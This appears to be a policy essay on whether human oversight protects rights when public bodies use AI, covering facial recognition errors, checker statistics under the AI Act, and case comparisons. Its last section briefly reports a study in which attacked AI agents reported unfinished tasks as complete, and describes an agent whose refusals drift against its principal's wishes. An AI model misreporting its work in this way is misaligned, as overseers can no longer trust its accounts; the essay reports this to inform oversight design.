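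In the best-known field study, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex attended six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live facial recognition in London in 2018 and 2019 and analysed 42 alerts. Staff rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26, but lost four of those people in the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22 and found the system had been wrong about 14 and right about eight. Even if all 16 rejected alerts were false, staff accepted 14 of 30 false matches, or nearly half. The researchers also reported that officers tended to presume they should intervene once the system had raised an alert.

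The software has improved much since then. The Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. Gikay (2026), who supports the technology, cites the same report for over 900 arrests of wanted people in a year. These figures suggest that fewer innocent people now reach the human check, but they are not evidence that the check itself has improved. Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. That number is too small to prove bias, but it is enough to justify investigating.

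Errors still get past officers. Computer Weekly reports that Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife campaigner whom the London system misidentified, joined a legal challenge against the police and called the technology "stop and search on steroids". Essex Police suspended its live system in March 2026 after finding accuracy and bias risks.

### Wrongful arrests after a confirmed match

A false match in live identification usually comes to light in the street, where the person can show ID. After a database search, the police may not meet the person until the arrest. The clearest recent cases come from the United States, where the AI Act does not apply. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union had counted at least 15 people arrested since 2019 after bad matches. This count covers only known cases and gives no error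 rate, because nobody knows how many searches the police made or how many wrongly accused people never learned the reason.

One of the 15 was Jalil Richardson. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, used facial recognition on an image of a man selling a stolen car, and it returned Richardson as an 85% match. He lived 400 miles away, and his time cards showed him at work during the sale. He spent 86 days in custody before prosecutors dropped the charges, and says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office denies that the match was decisive, but Reason found only one other investigative step, a photo line-up shown to the witness and his brother.

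A line-up may not be the independent check by two people that it appears to be, as the ACLU explains in a lawsuit for another man arrested in the Jacksonville area. The software picks someone who resembles the culprit, and the police then surround his photo with pictures of people who resemble him, not the culprit. If the culprit isn't in the line-up, the man the software picked is innocent but may well look the most like the culprit, and an honest witness will point to him.

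Officers can make the same mistake. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that the officer in charge seems to have relied on the facial recognition match and a comparison with her driving licence and social media photos. Her lawyer cleared her with bank records showing that she was buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

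In another case, a bank investigator told police in Maryland that facial recognition had identified Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The police did not mention the technology when they sought charges, according to The Spokesman-Review's *'That wasn't me'*, and she spent six months in jail. A court official reviews such charges but could not judge the reliability of a match that the application left out. Article 26(10) requires each use to be recorded in the police file, which might prevent this in the EU if the file reaches whoever decides on the charges.

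The Jacksonville police arrested a supermarket manager on suspicion of trying to meet a 13-year-old girl. The real offender had sent an undercover officer two photos taken from the manager's Facebook page, so the facial match was correct but the police had the wrong man. Having more people check the match would not have helped him, because a careful check would have confirmed it. A careful check would also have confirmed the match in *Glukhin v. Russia*.

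### Two checkers in numbers

Suppose a system produces 50 false matches, and each checker wrongly confirms 20% of the false matches she sees. The first checker confirms ten. If the second judges independently, she confirms 20% of those ten, so two innocent people remain under suspicion. If she always follows the first, all ten remain under suspicion. In either case, the log would have two names for each match.

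Even when two checkers work independently, how often they agree depends on the faces. Suppose ten of the 50 people are close lookalikes, whom each checker confirms 80% of the time, and the other 40 are easy cases, whom each confirms 5% of the time. Each checker still confirms ten in total, but both would now confirm the same six or seven people, nearly all of them lookalikes (10 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4, plus 0.1 from the easy cases). This is probably closer to real conditions than the simple calculation, because the software picks people for their resemblance to the suspect.

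Using a third person to settle disagreements also weakens the rule. Article 14(5) requires confirmation by "at least two" people but doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. If an office asks a third colleague whenever the first two disagree, and accepts the majority decision, about five of the 50 false matches are still confirmed, even if all three people judge independently.

| How the checks work | False matches that survive, out of 50 |
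|---|---|
| One checker | 10 |
| Two independent checkers | 2 |
| Two independent checkers, with a third to settle disagreements | About 5 |
| Two separate checkers, when ten of the faces are close lookalikes | 6 or 7 |
| A second checker who always follows the first | 10 |

The second check also rejects some true matches. If each checker correctly confirms 90 of 100 true matches, two independent checkers would both confirm only 81. In a shoplifting case, losing nine leads seems justified if it spares eight innocent people an arrest. In a search for an abducted child, the police could reasonably follow up every lead, so long as they treated each one as a person to look for and not as a suspect to arrest.

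### Keeping the checks separate

The most important step is to hide the first verdict until the second checker has recorded her own. In an experiment by Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), 376 volunteers judged how similar pairs of faces were, and an earlier verdict on a pair shifted their judgements whether they believed it came from a computer or a person. Hiding the similarity score would also help, since a figure like "85%" encourages the automation bias that the rest of Article 14 is meant to address. So would hiding any criminal record. Williams had old convictions for bad cheques, which made it easier to believe that she was the woman in the pictures.

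A constable who knows that her sergeant wants an arrest may agree with him because of his rank, even if the software hides his answer. A checker from another unit would be better, and recital 73 allows the two to come from different organisations. The office should also choose checkers by testing them on difficult pairs, because passport officers varied widely in skill and their experience was a poor guide to it. If the two checkers disagree, the office should treat the match as failed unless new evidence turns up.

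Two people who look at the same pair of photos will make many of the same mistakes. It would be safer for one to compare the faces and the other to check where the candidate was at the time, using work records, travel or phone data. For Richardson, a call to his employer would probably have been enough. Article 14(5) requires both to verify the identification, but does not say both must do so by looking at photos. Pinellas County's sheriff, whose office runs the Florida database, says results are never "matches" and always need independent investigation.

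## Whether oversight suits rights-sensitive uses

Public bodies usually defend a fraud score or a face search by pointing to the person who can overrule it. This defence makes four claims:

- overseers can spot the system's errors;
- they are free to act on what they find;
- their corrections improve outcomes;
- someone remains answerable for the result.

If overseers miss errors or cannot act on them, or if they make decisions worse, the system will harm people about as often as it would without oversight. If nobody is answerable, the people it harms have no one to seek redress from.

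*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) concludes that people mostly can't do what such oversight policies ask, and that the policies make flawed tools look safe enough to adopt. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that prescribe human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Seven asked for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. None required anyone to test, before an algorithm came into use, whether officials could oversee it.

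### Overseers can spot errors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified a problem with this claim in 1983. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check the machine's work, which she called "an impossible task". Green adds that judging a prediction is harder than making one. Officials who need a fraud score because they can't tell which claimants are fraudulent would also struggle to tell when the score is wrong.

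The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and sometimes suggested chemotherapy that didn't suit the patient. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch such mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it.

Amoroso replies that people, even if they are no more accurate than machines, fail differently because they understand what a case is about. A fraud score registers a €3,000 deposit, but an official who sees "student loan" on the bank statement knows that the money isn't income, even if she would be bad at estimating fraud rates across a city.

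An official can correct an AI score when the two make different mistakes, but that doesn't make correction likely. Suppose a score misjudges 100 of 1,000 claims, an official working alone would misjudge 200, and only 20 claims would be misjudged by both. The official would be right on 80 of the score's 100 mistakes. But she and the score would disagree on 260 claims, and the score would be right on 180 of them. To do better than the score alone, she has to settle more than 180 of these disagreements correctly, or about 70%. She would settle only 80 correctly if she always trusted her own judgment, and she would add nothing if she always followed the score.

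She can reach 70% if she has something to check against, such as a payslip or a phone call to the claimant. The claim that overseers can spot errors therefore holds only for some errors. An official can find out today that a record belongs to someone else with the same name, but nobody can know today that a man predicted to reoffend within two years will not.

### They are free to act

Many overseers have an override they can't really use. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades after the pandemic stopped exams. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered most. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help with a review, it faced non-disclosure agreements and little engagement.

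A defender of oversight can fairly say that these are management failures that managers can fix. Allegheny County's screeners departed from their score about a third of the time. The Platform Work Directive bars platforms from punishing overseers for overriding a system, and other laws could do the same. Amoroso recommends that institutions reward critical scrutiny and make it safe for staff to intervene.

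The organisation that would have to change often benefits from current practice. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and a benefits office that has promised savings will be reluctant to see its score overruled. But freedom to act is the easiest of the four claims for an outsider to test, because an inspector can read the appraisal rules and count how many overrides managers reversed.

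The EDPS usefully suggests that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the office should presume that the system is deciding by itself and provide effective oversight on that basis. The office would then have to consider what would happen to claimants if its officials approved every recommendation, and would need to find that outcome acceptable.

### Their corrections improve outcomes

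Green cites studies showing that judges in several American jurisdictions often overrule risk scores that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, which raises detention rates. The studies also show that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff decisions produced a smaller racial gap than the algorithm alone would have. It seems that the freedom to override an algorithm can help or harm, depending on who uses it and why.

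Green's deeper objection is that a need for frequent overrides is a sign of a bad tool, even if the agency praises its staff for making them. If an algorithm is inaccurate or leaves out something essential to the decision, the agency should fix it or stop using it.

One objection is that the studies Green relies on mostly count every error equally, although some errors matter more than others for people's rights. A check that clears innocent claimants may be worth having even if it lets more guilty ones through and lowers accuracy. This objection is a good one if the corrections mostly favour the people at risk, but the American judges' corrections mostly went against them.

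An office could build this asymmetry into its rules by letting one official clear a flagged claimant but requiring a second signature before anyone stops payment to a claimant who was not flagged. VioGén appears to have worked on this principle, since Spanish officers could raise a woman's risk rating but not lower it. The approach has no obvious use in child protection, where leaving a child at home and taking a child away can both be disastrous.

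### Someone remains answerable

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, made the best-known objection to this claim in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argues that in a highly automated system the human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots who were used to supervising it immediately had to fly by hand. Elish says people do badly when they have to step into an emergency at the last minute.

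The EDPS describes a similar case from 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators blamed her distraction but also found that Uber had done too little to make sure she was paying attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

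Green finds the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the officers, with the chief citing "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors bear more of the responsibility, because they chose to use the system in the American city with the largest share of Black residents.

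Human oversight can thus let an organisation promote a system's accuracy while playing down its influence on decisions. Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a "second opinion" that a person would review. Such descriptions sometimes bring a legal advantage. Wilson and colleagues point out that the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the EU dropped in 2025, excluded systems in which a human played a role. This would have given vendors a reason to claim that a person was "in the loop" without saying what that person did.

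Green gives examples of oversight making bad tools look respectable, but he doesn't measure how often this happens or whether agencies would have adopted fewer algorithms without oversight. The AI Act partly avoids the problem, since adding a person at the end of the process doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. FRA's interviews suggest the concern is still justified, because organisations relied heavily on oversight with little evidence that it worked.

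Blaming the operator need not excuse anyone else. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a philosophical paper by Kevin Baum and three co-authors, rejects the idea that more responsibility for one person means less for others. It also distinguishes being answerable, which means owing people reasons, from deserving blame. Someone who deploys a system is answerable for the harms her role obliges her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions.

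The paper is about AI agents, but its reasoning also applies to a fraud score. The official would have to explain what she did with the file, the head of the office why he bought the score, and the vendor why the score counted a loan as income. Baum and his co-authors leave open who should pay compensation, which a claimant who has lost his flat may care about more than an explanation. They show that an overseer needn't become a scapegoat, but an employer could still make her one.

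### Being heard by a person

Some defenders of human involvement would want it even if it never improved a decision. Green cites research in which people saw decisions by algorithms as less fair and less trustworthy than decisions by people, and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. He also cites the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice needs human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context. But the legal scholar Aziz Huq, whom Green also cites, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision.

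This argument supports a hearing much more than oversight. An official who checks scores on a screen never meets the claimant, so she can't show him the respect of listening, however careful she is. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to be heard before an EU institution takes a measure that would adversely affect them, and the Court of Justice treats this as a general principle that also binds national authorities applying EU law. A designated overseer does not fulfil this right unless she also considers what the person has to say.

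Human contact does not guarantee respect, as the Dutch officials who spoke of an "Antillean nest" showed. Some decisions also don't need it. A claimant whose payment a computer approves overnight has probably lost nothing by not meeting anyone, and is unlikely to want to wait six weeks for a person to decide. The argument from dignity applies mainly to decisions against someone. In those cases a hearing also has a practical benefit, because the claimant often knows the one fact that shows the score is wrong.

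### Bans and decisions reserved for people

Green argues that some uses would remain unjust even if the system were accurate and the overseer perfect, and that better oversight would then do harm by making them harder to oppose. The facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia*, which found the right man, is an example of such a use. Green wants "red lines", or outright bans, for these uses, including police facial recognition and predictive policing. The AI Act bans some practices, but when 62 civil society organisations asked for red lines before the Commission's 2021 proposal, the Commission classed most of the uses they named as high-risk instead.

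A ban also removes systems that help, and the people who decide in their place may do worse. Even critics of VioGén hardly think that women would be safer without it. Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its work in other ways. This is true, but a police force that drops a risk score may not get the money for trained specialists. The case for a ban is strongest where even a correct output would cause harm.

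A milder alternative is to reserve the decision itself for a person. Under Recital 61 of the AI Act, AI tools may support judges but not replace them, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals aren't binding, and this one doesn't address how much a tool may influence a judge who still signs the judgment.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to limit the influence of risk scores on sentencing. The case concerned COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again within two years. The court let judges consider the score as long as it didn't determine the sentence, and required a written list of concerns about the tool to accompany each score. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

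Green's criticism of this reasoning is hard to answer. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no point in showing a judge a score that may not change any. A court could avoid this contradiction by saying that the score may tip a close case but never decide one alone. Some defendants would then spend longer in prison because of their score, and they would need a real opportunity to contest it. Reserving a decision for a person means most when that person decides before seeing the output, or without it.

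### Testing before use, and Amsterdam's attempt

Green proposes that before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, an agency should have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits that decision. If staff are to oversee it, the agency would also need evidence that they can. Green suggests experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the algorithm is in use. The agency would publish its report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has such a procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the council's consent.

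Amsterdam nearly put the testing part of this into practice. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed what happened in 2025. The city had built a model called Smart Check to pick out social assistance applications that deserved closer investigation. To avoid another childcare benefits affair, it left out nationality, chose a type of model whose workings staff could explain, and consulted a council that represents welfare recipients. The council opposed the plan.

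Tests on past cases showed that the first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others. The city adjusted the weights of the training data, and the gap shrank. In a three-month pilot on new applications in 2023, however, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Amsterdam abandoned it that November.

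Smart Check would have passed the usual test of having a person in charge, because caseworkers would have investigated every flag and taken every decision. The pilot led the city to stop it before coming to depend on it. The case also shows that a system can look fair on past cases and become unfair in use, so testing on past cases is not enough. A drawback of a live pilot is that it tries out the system on real applicants.

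Testing a system doesn't settle what should happen next. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose past investigations had supplied the data for the first, biased version of its model. Some offices also lack the money for a model they may discard, though an office that can't afford to test a system perhaps shouldn't use it.

Democratic approval seems the weaker half of Green's proposal for these uses, because a vote makes leaders answerable to the public as a whole and may not protect a minority that the majority distrusts. The people a fraud score harms are usually few, poor and unpopular, and Dutch politicians had demanded a tough line on benefit fraud before the childcare affair.

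### Audits and institutionalised distrust

An audit of outcomes can find patterns that officials can't see when reviewing individual cases, and it doesn't depend on their staying alert. But it happens after the decisions are made, and cases can't be reopened unless someone has the power to act on the findings. In hiring, an auditor can compare selection rates but can't tell which rejections were mistakes.

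Johann Laux's article *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) applies an idea from democratic theory to the people who oversee AI, who may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies limit terms of office, divide powers and let courts review decisions in case officials behave badly, and people can trust the institutions because of these safeguards. Laux thinks AI oversight should have similar safeguards, including a duty to justify decisions, mandates that expire, collective decisions, transparency and review by others.

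In a benefits office, this could mean rotating officials between teams so that nobody comes to rely too much on one score, having two people decide on suspensions, and publishing the share of wrong flags that reviewers miss. An advantage is that, unlike ordinary oversight, this doesn't require every official to be vigilant.

Distrust can easily make things worse if it is directed at the wrong decisions. Polish counsellors had to justify every departure from the software in writing, and they changed fewer than one in a hundred profiles. Officials should have to give reasons when a decision harms a person, whether or not they agree with the software. If an official has to write three sentences to suspend a payment and none to continue it, accepting a fraud flag no longer takes less effort than rejecting it.

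### Four criteria

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about a particular use before relying on human oversight.

- **Checking.** Does the overseer have a source outside the system that could show the output to be wrong?
- **Time.** Can she consult this source before the output takes effect, with the number of cases she actually has?
- **Reversal.** If she misses an error, can someone put the person back roughly where he would have been?
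- **Hearing.** Can the affected person put his case to someone who has the power to change the outcome?

Good answers to the other questions don't make up for a bad answer to the first. For example, an official with a whole day per file still can't check a prediction about the next two years. A source is no use to her if she doesn't have time to consult it. Whether a decision can be reversed determines how many missed errors are tolerable, so a use with permanent consequences needs either near-perfect checking or other safeguards. A hearing matters in itself and also gives the official facts for the check.

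The EDPS (2026) takes a similar position in its checklist, which calls for more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. But some high-risk uses may need more protection than any oversight process can provide, however formal. Green accounts for this by asking how much individual discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can handle most of the task, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. Green's scheme addresses whether to use a system at all, while the four criteria address how much of the protection the overseer can provide once an office uses one.

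### Five uses compared

| Use | Checking | Time | Reversal | Hearing | How much oversight can carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Single facts, but not patterns | Rarely enough | Seldom, once someone else has the job | Usually none | Little |
| Flagging benefit claims | Good, from records and the claimant | Enough, if the office allows it | Good for money, poor for a lost home | Easy to arrange | A lot, if payments continue meanwhile |
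| Assessing asylum evidence | Often poor | Usually some | None after a removal to danger | An interview is normal | Some for facts, little for credibility |
| Police risk scores | Poor, except for the inputs | Varies | None after a killing; partial after a detention | Good for victims, weaker for suspects | Little for lowering protection or taking liberty |
| Sentencing | Poor, except for the inputs | Usually enough | An appeal can't return time in prison | Good, in open court | Little for the prediction |

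**Hiring** does badly on nearly every criterion. A recruiter can open a CV and see that the software misread a date, but she can't open 4,000 of them, and the worst errors are patterns visible only across many CVs. Rejected applicants rarely know enough to object. Regulators would protect them better by requiring employers to compare selection rates between groups and to have people read a random sample of the applications the software ranked low.

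Benefit checks are the most promising case for human oversight, because most of the facts are already in a file or the claimant can supply them, and an office can repay money it wrongly withheld. But if payments stop as soon as the software flags a claim, as they did in the Netherlands, the harm comes before an official reviews the claim, and a later repayment won't give a family back the home it has lost. An office that keeps paying until an official has heard the claimant can safely rely a good deal on that official's review.

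**Asylum** cases include a hearing and often allow some time, but the events in question happened far away. Since 2017, Germany's asylum office has used software that estimates an applicant's dialect from a voice recording. An official who doesn't know the language can't hear a mistake. She could ask a linguist, but doing so every time would mean the software saves little work. A wrong rejection may lead to torture or death. Oversight might be adequate for a tool that finds documents, because the official can read them herself. It shouldn't be the main protection against a wrong estimate of where someone comes from or whether he is lying.

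**Police risk scores** predict events, so an officer can correct the data behind a score but not the forecast. From 2017 the police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to rate a suspect's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision, but the EDPS reports that they often followed the tool's ratings, which helped to determine whether they charged a suspect or sent him to a rehabilitation programme. A suspect can argue that the tool got his record wrong, but he can't prove that he won't reoffend. Officers can reasonably use a score to give a possible victim more protection, but they have much less reason to rely on it, or on their own review of it, to withdraw protection or hold someone in custody.

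**Sentencing** has the best-qualified overseer of the five uses. A judge is independent, usually has time, hears the defendant and gives reasons that a higher court can review. These conditions aren't enough to make oversight succeed. A judge can't verify a probability of rearrest any better than a police officer can, and American judges used their discretion over such scores to detain more people. The safest course is to keep risk scores out of decisions about how long someone spends in prison. Judges could still use software to find precedents, which they can read for themselves.

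### Systems that act in many steps

The four criteria assume a single output that someone can check, but an AI agent that carries out dozens of steps may never produce one. Baum and his co-authors give the example of an agent that manages email and meetings for the head of a research group. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week it mostly turns away students, which the head of the group would never have wanted. If she approved every refusal herself, there would be little point in having the agent. If she looked only at weekly totals, she would notice the pattern after the students had gone without supervision.

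They propose doing much of the overseeing beforehand. The person in charge writes a "normative agenda" that sets out what the agent should pursue, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a question, and when it must return a matter to her. Afterwards she reviews what it did, looks for patterns she dislikes and revises the agenda. While the agent works, she can still step in at the points she chose in advance.

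Suppose a benefits office uses an agent that compares records, writes to employers, asks claimants for documents and closes a claim if they don't reply. Each letter may be reasonable, so an official who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong. But a cleaner with four employers gets five letters in a month, misses one and loses her benefit, while an office worker with one employer gets none. An agenda could limit the number of requests, forbid the agent to close claims, and require it to refer a case to an official whenever the records conflict or the claimant asks for one. These limits would protect the cleaner even if nobody noticed how many letters she had received, because only an official could close her claim.

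This can also fail if the official leaves something important out of the agenda, the software doesn't represent it properly, the agent doesn't follow it, or nobody reads the records afterwards. Baum and his co-authors cite a study in which researchers attacked live agents and catalogued eleven kinds of failure, including agents reporting unfinished tasks as complete. An office therefore can't rely on the agent's account of its work and should check it against the payment system and the letters sent.

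They also accept that an agenda and a schedule of inspections could become "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator and changes nothing. They argue that a substantive agenda gives reasons rather than a flat list of rules, and that real inspection looks at the whole course of the agent's actions. This makes theatre easier to recognise but doesn't prevent it. They say, more bluntly than most writers on oversight, that deployers should wait if the technology can't support these conditions, and that the record of current agents suggests the conditions are not yet in place. They think whether Article 14 of the AI Act would also require waiting depends on the case, because it ties oversight measures to the risk, the system's autonomy and its context.

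Their analysis covers one person supervising one or more agents. It doesn't cover several people sharing the supervision, or an institution in charge of an agent, as nearly every public body would be. In a benefits office, a policy team might write the agenda, officials might read the records and a vendor might update the model, and the paper doesn't establish who would then have to answer to the cleaner. Until that is settled, an office has good reason to confine agents to steps it can undo, such as collecting documents, and to have an official hear the claimant before anyone stops a payment.
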